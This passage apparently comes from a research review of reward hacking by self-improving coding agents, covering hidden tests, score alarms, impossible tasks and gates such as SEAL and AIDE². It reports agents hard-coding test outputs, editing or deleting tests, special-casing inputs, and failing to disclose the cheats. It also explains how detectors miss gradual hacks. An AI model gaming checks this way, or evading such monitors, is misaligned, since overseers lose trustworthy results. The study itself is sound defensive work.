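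Codex produced a real exploit on the C compiler task. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting program recognized each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it selected programs by visible score.

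Better visible tests narrowed the gap on only some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others.

### One gap worked by hand

The size of a gap depends heavily on what the hidden tests contain. A good example is Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Zhao and colleagues ran it on SpecBench's C compiler tests, which had played no part in its development. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, which corresponds to

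Δ = 45/46 − 249/299 = 0.978 − 0.833 = 0.145,

or 14.5 points.

Almost all the hidden failures came from 61 tests that contain invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. A compiler should reject these programs, but this one accepted many of them. It passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs that combined several features. If the hidden set had contained only those tests, the gap would have been less than one point. Rejecting invalid programs is a separate ability, so these failures aren't evidence of whether the compiler can combine the features in the visible tests.

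The same compiler can have a gap of less than one point or of 31 points, depending on which tests count as hidden. Another 150 of the hidden tests came from GCC's "torture" suite, a large public collection of test programs. The compiler had been developed to pass that suite, and the finished version passed all of it, so those 150 tests were not really hidden. Without them, it passed 99 of the remaining 149, or 66.4%, and the gap becomes 31 points.

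### EvilGenie: hidden tests, edited files and model judges

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared hidden tests with two other ways to catch hacks. The agents attempted 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder that also held the visible test cases and the script that ran them, and they could edit everything in the folder. For each problem, Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, as hidden tests. The other two methods were to flag any change to the test files and to have language models judge the final solutions. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

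Fourteen solutions from three commercial coding agents passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. The reviewers classed seven of these as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many cases without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that each failed only one hidden test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case.

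The hidden tests also missed some shortcuts. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code, which was running Claude Sonnet 4 at the time, passed every hidden test. One of its heuristics solved small inputs by brute force and returned 0 for large ones. If the test cases rarely include a large input with an answer other than 0, a random selection of them will rarely expose this shortcut.

Both kinds of error occur because hidden cases measure how often a program is wrong, whatever the reason. A shortcut that gives the wrong answer on 5% of the cases in the pool has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten random hidden cases. An honest program with a bug that affects 5% of cases has the same chance of passing, and so a 40% chance of looking like a hack. Shortcuts that fail on 30% of cases are much easier to catch, since they pass all ten only about 3% of the time.

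Among these three agents, only Google's Gemini CLI changed the test files. In several cases it deleted them after solving the problem correctly. Once it edited the test script. Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking, although the solution was correct and also passed the original script. File monitoring therefore caught unwanted behaviour, but none of it had produced a false success.

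The model judges did best. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to a good judge in clear cases, although they might be useful as a first filter that takes few resources. The evidence is thin because only 12 of the 308 submissions were confirmed as hacks. People mainly reviewed the flagged solutions and spot-checked some of the rest, so a hack that every check missed would probably have been counted as honest.

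Judges had more trouble with the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes. On these, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. Agents also cheated more, perhaps because some of these problems were almost impossible to pass honestly. Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine.

Contest solutions are also short, which makes them easier to judge than an agent's long run. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a newer benchmark for judges, the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on two collections of long runs with tools than on the other material. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) also reports that judges tended to mistake deliberately hollow implementations for poor engineering.

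### What the gap measures

It helps to split the gap into parts. Let p_val be the program's average pass rate on new tests of the visible kind, and p_test its average on new tests of the hidden kind. Then

Δ = (s_val − p_val) + (p_val − p_test) + (p_test − s_test).

The term s_val − p_val is how much the visible score overstates performance on similar new cases. Memorized answers increase it, but so do accidental overfitting and luck in choosing the best of many versions. The term p_val − p_test is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of test for this program, and p_test − s_test comes from chance in which hidden cases were selected.

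The lookup-table compiler would fail almost any new program, even a simple one, so nearly all of its 97-point gap comes from overfitting to the visible tests. The database with a 65-point gap would probably pass new tests of single features, so its gap exists mainly because the hidden tests are harder. A third set of tests, new but of the same kind as the visible ones, would distinguish these two cases, but it would not show whether the overfitting was deliberate. Codex's lookup table was clearly an exploit, but the evidence for that was its code rather than its score.

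Cheating can also look like a difference in difficulty between the visible and hidden tests. A kernel that works only for the input shapes in the public test may pass new tests with those shapes but fail in a full model. Hidden tests drawn from the same pool as the visible ones, as in EvilGenie, are about equally hard but miss shortcuts that work across the whole pool. Harder hidden tests, as in SpecBench, catch more of those shortcuts but also penalize honest programs that are not good enough.

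A small positive gap is normal even in honest runs. In BaitBench, about 70% of the runs judged honest scored at least slightly worse on the hidden data. On the classification task, their median gap was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 25 points for runs judged to be hacks. The judges saw the hidden scores when they labelled the runs, so this comparison is not an independent test of the gap. Prasad and colleagues also built the tasks so that exploiting the shortcut would cause a large drop, which makes hacks unusually easy to distinguish from honest runs. For most benchmarks, nobody knows in advance how large a gap honest work should produce.

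## Experiments with alarms on suspicious scores

A hidden test needs extra cases and becomes less useful as the loop reuses them. A score alarm often takes fewer resources, because it checks for oddities in scores that the system already produces or can get by re-running a few cases. An alarm can rarely settle whether a change is a hack, so its main use is to pick out changes for a person or model to inspect. The table lists the main kinds of alarm.

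| What sets off the alarm | An honest change that could also do so | A hack that would escape |
|---|---|---|
| The score jumps by far more than the run's usual step | A real breakthrough | A series of small hacks |
| A gain on one benchmark does not appear on related ones | A skill that only this benchmark needs | A hack that works on all of them |
| Most of a gain comes from tasks with known exploits | A skill that those tasks happen to share | An exploit that nobody has found |
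| The score moves when only irrelevant features change, such as layout | A real but fragile ability | A false answer that convinces the judge in any layout |
| The result is one that no honest agent could reach | Almost none, if the limit is correct | A hack that stays within the limit |

### Why many flags are false

Suppose a loop proposes 100 changes, of which 5 are hacks. An alarm that catches 80% of hacks and flags 5% of honest changes will, on average, flag 4 hacks and 4.75 honest changes. About 46% of the flagged changes are hacks, because honest changes outnumber hacks 19 to 1.

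Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last hack. If the alarm still caught four of the five hacks but flagged only 1% of honest changes, about 81% of its flags would be real. If it caught all five but still flagged 5% of honest changes, only 51% would be real. This share falls when hacks are rarer. At the 0.8% cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, about 1 in 9 of the original alarm's flags would be real.

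Inspecting nine of every 100 changes may be manageable. Automatically rejecting every flagged change is riskier, because an alarm that responds to large gains will tend to flag the best honest changes. Running the alarm only on changes that the gate is about to accept also helps, because hacks are more common among them. If the gate accepts all 5 hacks and 20 honest changes, the same alarm flags 4 hacks and 1 honest change. It would probably flag more than one honest change in practice, since the accepted changes have unusually good scores.

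Ordinary mistakes can also look like hacks. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) points out that honest failures are far more common than manipulation, so a monitor that treats every gap between score and real progress as a hack sends its reviewers many false alarms.

### Jumps and outliers

A simple jump alarm records how much the score changes at each step and flags any rise more than three standard deviations above the average. This works well on crude hacks. In early runs of *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents sometimes reported speedups of more than 1,000 times. The benchmark reused its inputs, so after the first run a kernel could return a stored answer instead of calculating it.

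The same rule misses hacks that are small enough. Suppose the average step is 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1, so the alarm goes off at 3.5 points. Ten hacks worth 2 points each would add 20 points without triggering it. If the system keeps updating its average, the hacks also make larger steps look normal. A real breakthrough worth 10 points would trigger the alarm, so an automatic penalty on outlier scores, such as the one in the self-improving agent AIDE², risks punishing breakthroughs too.

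Slow hacks seem to be common, at least in reinforcement learning. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Shihab, Akter and Sharma studied five learning algorithms in 15 games and simulations, and had experts label 2,156 episodes. Their later paper, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026), reports that hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%, so even a perfect alarm for sudden changes would have missed most of it.

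Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors, two of which resemble score alarms. One flags scores far outside the usual range, and the other looks for sudden changes and other odd patterns in the reward. Together, the six detectors had an F1 score, which balances missed hacks against false alarms, of 80.0. Removing either of the two alarm-like detectors lowered that score by only about one point. Removing the detector that compares the reward with the true objective caused the largest drop, about four points, but that detector can't work in a loop without a hidden test.

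Together, the six detectors caught 81.7% of hacks, and 78.4% of their flags were correct, in a labelled set where 21.3% of episodes contained hacking. These figures imply that the detectors flagged about 6% of honest episodes. With the same detection rates, if only 5% of episodes contained hacking, about 41% of flags would be correct.

Akter and colleagues also examined 50 false alarms and 50 missed hacks. Of the false alarms, 42% were useful exploration. One simulated runner set off an alarm by trying to move backwards, which eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency. Gradual drift accounted for 22% of the missed hacks. In one, a recommendation system slowly moved towards clickbait, but its divergence measure reached only 0.24, below the alarm threshold of 0.30.

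### Looking for unusual behaviour

Anomaly detection for reward hacking goes back to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The researchers trained agents with rewards that only roughly matched what the designers wanted. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway and was rewarded for high average speed. Small models merged into the traffic, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving quickly and left its passengers stuck.

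Across nine such rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective in five cases, and in four of these the change was abrupt. The measured reward was high when the agent hacked, so it could not be used to detect the hacking. Pan and colleagues therefore looked for unusual behaviour instead of unusual scores. Their detectors start from a trusted policy, an agent that people have checked and found acceptable. At regular points in a run, a detector compares the probabilities that the trusted policy and the new one assign to each possible action, and combines the differences into a single anomaly score.

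One study tested three detectors on five tasks. It scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random problematic policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. One detector, which averaged the differences over a run, reached 89% on a traffic task but only 45% on a task about pandemic policy. Another, which used the range of the differences, reached 88% on the pandemic task but 57% on a different traffic task. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and nothing indicated beforehand which one would suit a new task.

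The samples were also small, with 10 to 23 policies per task. On the task with the fewest policies, a result of 81% means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. About half of the policies were problematic, a far higher share than most improvement loops would produce.

In a self-improvement loop, the incumbent could serve as the trusted policy. But a candidate has to behave differently to do better, so distance from the incumbent alone cannot distinguish a hack from an improvement. Pan and colleagues also warn that if developers use a detector during training, the agent will learn to get around it.

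### Changing features that should not matter

Evaluator stress tests check whether scores depend on features that shouldn't affect them. Akter and colleagues tested each answer from language models trained to get high scores from an AI judge. Such models can learn that bullet points and headings score well whatever the text says.

1. Make five versions with a different format but the same content. The average drop in the judge's score is Δ_fmt.
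2. Make five versions with the same format, but paraphrase the text or extract its main points. The average drop is Δ_cnt.
3. Calculate G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Flag the answer if G exceeds a threshold, typically 0.6.

Changing the format of one good summary lowered its score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15, so G was about 0.35 and the test did not flag it. The judge gave a repetitive summary full of bullet points 8.2 out of 10, while people gave it 5.1. Changing its format lowered the score by 0.31 and changing its content raised it by 0.12, so G was about 1.6, well above the threshold.

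Akter and colleagues state that G always lies between 0 and 1, but their formula can give values outside that range. If the format drop in that example had been 0.10 instead of 0.31, G would have been about −5 and the test would have missed a gain that came entirely from format. Both kinds of rewrite must also preserve the meaning to pass the paper's validity checks, so paraphrasing a good answer may hardly change its score. Δ_cnt would then be a poor measure of how much the content matters.

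Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors and tried them on 1,200 answers that people had labelled. According to the abstract, 74.2% of flags were correct and the system caught 78.6% of gaming. The detailed results show these figures for summarization with GPT-4 as the judge, while one of the overall tables shows 71.7% and 75.2%. Removing the stress test lowered the F1 score from 73.4 to 69.4, so it helped, but much of the system's performance came from the other detectors.

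On its own, the stress test caught 76% of format-based gaming. It caught only 12% to 18% of confident false claims, flattery and invented citations, which fool the judge in any layout. A detector that tracks agreement between the judge and human raters caught 67% to 71% of these, but it requires human ratings. When Akter and colleagues trained models to evade the stress test, the share of gaming it caught fell to 68.7%.

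None of these models rewrote its own harness, but the idea should carry over to agents that do. In the loops where Ding and colleagues found that the harness had recorded which answer option was usually correct, shuffling the options would remove the gain. Codex's lookup table worked by recognizing the exact text of SpecBench's visible test programs, so renaming variables in those programs would probably have exposed it.

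### Gains that appear only on some tasks

A harness that has really become better at programming should usually improve on more than one programming benchmark. The closest experimental evidence for an alarm on diverging benchmarks comes from Akter and colleagues' agreement tracker. During one training run, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the alarm went off at the fourth. Across all their runs, it typically gave three checkpoints' warning before people noticed a drop in quality. A second benchmark is a weaker reference than human ratings, because the two benchmarks may share a flaw.

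A more specific alarm separates tasks with known exploits from the rest. Such tasks can greatly affect a model's measured ability. METR, an organization that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate for that model was 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts to cheat.

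In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. For each task, a language model wrote deliberately incorrect fixes, and Rajan ran the task's own tests on them. At least one incorrect fix passed on 14 tasks. Rajan then compared pass rates on these 14 exploitable tasks with those on the other 35, using 134 public submissions to the benchmark. After adjustment for human ratings of difficulty, pass rates were 14.14 percentage points higher on the exploitable tasks (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48). Without the adjustment, the difference was 25.64 points, and 123 of the 134 submissions had a higher pass rate on the exploitable tasks.

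This result is less conclusive than the narrow interval suggests, because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 exploitable tasks were easier in a way the difficulty ratings missed, nearly every submission would show the same difference. All 14 came from two software projects, Astropy and Django. The analysis also compares pass rates without checking whether the submitted fixes were wrong. Even if many were, that would not establish hacking, because weak tests also let through honest mistakes.

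Almost every submission did better on the exploitable tasks than on the others, so an alarm should measure how much that gap changes from the incumbent to the candidate. This would require many more tasks than Rajan's sample contains. With 14 exploitable tasks and 35 others, the gap for a single agent has a standard error of about 16 points when pass rates are near 50%, so the alarm could detect only a gain that was much larger on the exploitable tasks than on the others.

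Finding exploitable tasks is not difficult. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and found exploits in 22% of the tasks. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test of command-line work, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. It is harder to be sure that the remaining tasks are safe. Rajan's first attempts exposed only 9 of the 14 exploitable tasks, and the attacking model found the other 5 after seeing why its earlier attempts had failed.

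### Results that no honest agent could reach

Some limits come from physics. If a kernel must read 1 gigabyte from memory that supplies 2 terabytes per second, it needs at least half a millisecond. A faster time means the kernel skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) measures kernels against such hardware limits, but it still needs other checks. Its runtime tests and AI code review rejected 14.5% of submissions. The most common exploit was calculating with lower numerical precision than the task required, which can make a kernel faster without producing an impossible time.

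In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) create a logical limit instead. They change the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent that follows the specification must fail. An agent's cheating rate is the share of these tasks it passes. Each task has two versions.

- A one-off task changes one expected answer. If the specification implies that f(2) should be 4, the test demands 5.
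- A conflicting task keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so that f(2) must be both 4 and 5.

The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to their tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the changed tests on the official solution and on the unmodified code, and discarded any task where either passed. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

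Agents could see and edit the tests, but had instructions to leave them alone and to stop if they found a contradiction. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, counting calls so that the same input could give different answers, or changing what "equal" meant. In one task, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory answers.

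These rates depend heavily on the setup. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest ones. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting it stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them, but not from writing special cases to pass them. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero but also worsened performance on the original tasks.

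Newer models still vary widely in how often they cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench version on three Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All of these passes were on one-off tasks and used a special case. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at 20 impossible coding tasks.

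### Why impossible tasks rarely give false alarms, and what they miss

An alarm on an impossible task flags results that an honest agent should never produce, whereas most alarms flag results that are merely unlikely. This largely avoids the base-rate problem. Suppose such an alarm catches 40% of hacks and flags 0.1% of honest changes. If 5 of 100 changes are hacks, about 95% of the changes it flags would be hacks.

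Conflicting tasks are safer than one-off tasks because no ordinary function can return both 4 and 5 for the same input. In a one-off task, an honest solution with a bug could occasionally give the altered answer, although it would also have to pass all the other tests. Both kinds of task can still cause trouble if they are badly made. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) had to drop 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changed test files were broken.

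A pass shows that the agent broke the specification, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cheats. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that contradictory tests can leave an agent unsure what the user wants and lead it to make repairs and report them openly. Its own tasks look possible and include a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the coordinates of a photograph that the agent is supposed to locate by eye.

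Impossible tasks also miss several kinds of false gain. A harness that has memorized the correct answers, or whose score rose through luck or extra compute, will fail these tasks just as an honest one does, without setting off the alarm. The alarm catches blunt tampering, such as Wang and colleagues' example of an edit that replaces the measured accuracy with 1.0, provided the impossible tasks go through the same scoring code. But an agent may recognize an obviously contradictory task, behave well on it and cheat on one that is merely hard.

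To use this alarm in a loop, a developer can mix impossible tasks into each evaluation, much as the PROCTOR system does with its unpassable case. If there are 20 such tasks and each attempt is independent, an agent that cheats at Sonnet 5.5's rate of 21.7% has a 99% chance of passing at least one. At Opus 5.5's rate of 2.8%, the chance is 43%. The developer needs to exclude passes on these tasks from the score, or the loop will favour the versions that cheat. The developer should also hide the results from the proposer, which could otherwise learn to recognize the impossible tasks and fail them on purpose.

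## Experiments with hidden tests that decide what is kept

In the earlier experiments with hidden tests, the hidden scores had no effect on the search. A hidden test can also be used to decide whether a candidate replaces the incumbent, which it does only if it scores well enough on cases the agent cannot see. A hack that raises only the public score then doesn't help a candidate get kept. But because the hidden score now guides the search, researchers need a sealed test to measure the final agent's ability, one whose results never influence which candidates the loop keeps.

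### How SEAL decides

Guo and colleagues designed SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop) for agents that write both a policy and the tests for it. The agent can still use its own tests for debugging, but those tests no longer determine which version is kept. One round works as follows.

1. The agent reads its current policy, its tests and their results, and submits a new version of both.
2. The system runs basic validity checks and rejects a candidate that fails them.
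3. It runs the agent's tests on the candidate and logs the result for later analysis.
4. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on a hidden audit, a fixed set of cases that the agent did not write and cannot see. Call the incumbent's average score b and the candidate's c.
5. It accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|).
6. After a rejection, it restores both the old policy and the old tests. Either way, the agent learns only whether the system accepted its candidate.

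The subtracted term is slack, equal to a fraction ρ of the incumbent's score or the fixed amount δ_min, whichever is larger. With ρ = 0.1 and δ_min = 1, a candidate that scores 18 can replace an incumbent that scores 20. The slack keeps the gate from rejecting an equally good candidate that scores slightly lower by chance. But it also permits a slow decline, because the gate compares each candidate with the current incumbent rather than the best version so far. Ten replacements in a row that each lower the score by 10% would leave about 35% of the original score.

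### Agents that mark their own work

Guo and colleagues tested this on programs that play Atari games. The agent could rewrite the playing program and its tests in each of ten rounds. The sealed final test was 30 full games under conditions the agent could not see, such as the game sometimes repeating the player's previous action.

Without any gate, seven models each wrote a final program for five games, making 35 programs. All scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, yet 15 scored below random play in the games themselves. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that scored −21, the lowest possible result, but random play averages −20.7, so they were about as bad as random play. The other nine are clearer failures. Qwen3.6-Plus wrote a Space Invaders program that scored 0.95 on its own tests but 0 in the game, where random play averages 148. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on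 its own tests for all five games, including Seaquest, where its program scored 0 in the game.

Some agents never found a good program, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 on the final test, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%.

Guo and colleagues also tried to improve the agents' tests without hiding anything. One rule allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and another required each candidate to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, each rule left four of the six models with a lower final score than with no protection. An agent can satisfy the first rule by adding strict tests of situations that rarely come up in play. Under the second, a program can get much worse and still beat the trivial baseline.

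### How much of the gain comes from rollback

SEAL judges candidates on hidden cases and restores the old version after a rejection. To separate the effects of these two features, Guo and colleagues ran another gate that also restores the old version but relies on the agent's own tests. The table gives the final Breakout scores when every condition received the same number of proposals.

| Model | No gate | Gate on the agent's own tests | SEAL |
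|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

Most of SEAL's 7.7-point gain came from rollback, since the gate on the agent's own tests alone produced 6.2 points. The hidden audit added the other 1.5. The agents found roughly equally good programs in all three conditions, with average peaks of 14.6 without a gate, 14.4 with the gate on their own tests and 15.8 with SEAL. By the end, they had lost 6.9 points without a gate and about half a point with either gate.

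A larger comparison, which has three runs per model but does not equalize the number of proposals, gave a different result. For the five models that finished in every condition, the average was 9.8 with no gate, 9.6 with the gate on the agent's own tests and 21.6 with SEAL, so rollback alone did not raise the average. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot rule out an advantage from extra search. The runs also varied widely, with one model's three SEAL runs differing by 52 points. The matched comparison is fairer but small, so it remains unclear how much the hidden audit adds to rollback.

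In another condition, the system used the same audit but told the agent the numerical audit scores after a rejection. Across six models, the average final score fell from 21.5 to 15.4. Five models did worse with the extra information, and one did equally well. Much of the drop comes from the model with the erratic runs, but without it the average still falls from 18.8 to 15.9. The theory of reused holdouts predicts a drop.

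The audit can also be wrong without any leak or tampering, because it covers only a limited sample of play. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL replaced its best program with one that scored higher on the audit (14.2, up from 12.7) but lower on the final test (13.8, down from 17.6). It then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0, and so kept the worse program to the end. The run still finished above the unprotected run's 12.2.

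SEAL raised the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons on other games, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Some of the gains are too small to mean much. For example, GPT-5.5's average on Ms. Pac-Man rose from 779 to 801, while individual runs differed by hundreds of points. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs were stuck at −21, so the gate had no skill to preserve.

### AIDE²: selecting a research agent by private scores

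Srikanth and colleagues applied a private gate to a more complex agent. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves the code for a task, such as training a model, and sees a public score after each attempt. When a fixed budget runs out, the agent returns the solution of its choice. The system scores that solution on private data and grades the agent by its average private score across all tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the new version only if its grade is higher than the current version's. Because the budget is fixed, a new version cannot earn a higher grade simply by using more resources on each task.

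The research agent never sees the private score, but the outer-loop agent sees the exact score of every earlier version. Under SEAL, the outer-loop agent would get only a yes or a no. After nearly 100 exact scores, the counting argument gives no useful guarantee about the next one, so the evidence that the agent improved has to come from tests outside the loop.

In the eight-day main run, the system accepted 7 of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The research agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs. The seven accepted rewrites gained an average of about 0.011 each, so some may have been accepted by chance.

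The private grade changed which rewrites survived. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public scores, so a gate on those scores would have accepted them. Some of these may have been good rewrites, since both scores are noisy and a good rewrite can do well on one and badly on the other.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran four agents on benchmarks that were not used in the selection. ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench resemble the tasks in the loop. In WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve a weather-forecasting model, a kind of task the loop had never included. The table gives the results with standard errors.

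| Benchmark | Starting agent | After five accepted rewrites | After all seven | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

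The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the loop found real improvements. Its lead over the human-built agent is less certain. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but about one standard error on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. WeatherBench 2 has only one task with three runs, and the human-built agent's results there varied widely. The last two accepted rewrites raised the private grade again, but outside the loop they clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

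### Fewer hacked kernels

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task that the loop had not used. They ran a version of the earlier kernel test on 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel and one of three models that used it in training. A pair counted as a hack if the kernel tested in isolation was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original, but crashed during training or kept less than half of that speedup.

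The starting agent hacked in 21 of 38 pairs (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%) and the human-built agent in 15 (39%). If the pairs were independent, the three-pair difference between the final and human-built agents would be about 0.7 standard errors, well within chance. The drop of nine pairs from the starting agent to the final one would be about two standard errors, which is more convincing but not conclusive.

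Like the earlier kernel test, this rule wrongly counts ordinary integration failures as hacks. A kernel must show a speedup in isolation to count as a hack, so an agent would also look more honest if it found fewer speedups. Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which rewrites lowered the rate.

### A useless penalty and a repaired scoring script

The final agent's code contains several features that appear to protect against false gains. Whenever the model writes code, the agent's code repeats an instruction that private data will determine the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalize. It also lowers each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates, a penalty meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with one lucky high score.

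Srikanth and colleagues replayed the outlier penalty over the agent's runs on the outside benchmarks and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. The penalty leaves the candidates in the same order. For example, if the median is 70 and the penalty is half a score's distance from it, scores of 80 and 90 become 75 and 80, so the solution with the suspicious 90 is still chosen. Without the replay, someone who read the code might well have credited the penalty with the fall in hacking.

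The agent also changed how one task produced its private score. The task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever one failed, and the final agent's code includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² could have exploited the broken evaluation but repaired it instead.

The repair seems legitimate, but it reveals a gap in the protection. A candidate's code could affect the script that calculated its private grade, so a hack could have changed the script in the same way. The gate would have treated a hack and a repair alike, because both raise the grade. The repair also makes grades from before and after it harder to compare. If the human-built agent ran without it, part of the final agent's 0.029 lead on the private grade may come from the repaired script. The outside benchmarks avoid this problem.

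### When deployment changes the world

SEAL's audit and its final test used the same games, which do not adapt to the player, but many real settings do adapt. A self-driving car that changes lanes more aggressively alters how nearby drivers behave, and a new poker strategy leads opponents to adjust. In such settings, a hidden test recorded before others adapted can give a higher score to a change that makes things worse, even if the test stayed secret and nobody gamed it.

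Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, call the relevant property Improvement Fidelity. It concerns two differences for each proposed replacement of an old policy by a new one:

- Δ_V is the new policy's score on the verifier minus the old policy's score.
- Δ\* is the new policy's value in the world that results from deploying it, minus the old policy's value in the world that results from deploying the old one.

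A verifier has high fidelity if Δ_V and Δ\* agree in sign and in order over the changes that the agent proposes. A verifier can be accurate over policies in general and still have low fidelity. Suppose 100 policies have true values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the verifier scores them all correctly except that it swaps the scores of two neighbours. Its average error is 0.0002. But if the agent always proposes replacing the better of those two with the worse, every change that the verifier approves lowers the true value.

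The effect of such errors depends on how close the candidates are. If the verifier misjudges each improvement by at most ε, the candidate it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one, so it always picks the best candidate when that candidate leads by more than 2ε.

Wang and colleagues tested this in simulations of two simple poker games, Leduc and Kuhn, and a multi-agent environment called Melting Pot. They examined 90 decisions, 30 in each, where an agent could adopt one of several proposed changes or none. In 51 of the 90, none of the options that the verifier ranked best were among the best after deployment. In a separate set of Leduc decisions, 2.5% of the changes that the verifier favoured were harmful when opponents had one step to adapt, and 51.7% were harmful when opponents had eight.

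Testing every candidate in an environment that can respond would address this problem but take a lot of resources. PIVOT-KG, proposed by Wang and colleagues, runs a limited number of these tests, choosing those most likely to change which candidate is selected. It starts with the verifier's estimates and a correction learned from earlier cases. For each untested candidate, it estimates how much a realistic test would reduce the expected loss from choosing wrongly, divided by the resources the test would use. It runs the test with the highest ratio, updates its estimates, and repeats until the resources for testing run out. It doesn't test candidates far behind the leader, because no plausible result would make one of them the winner.

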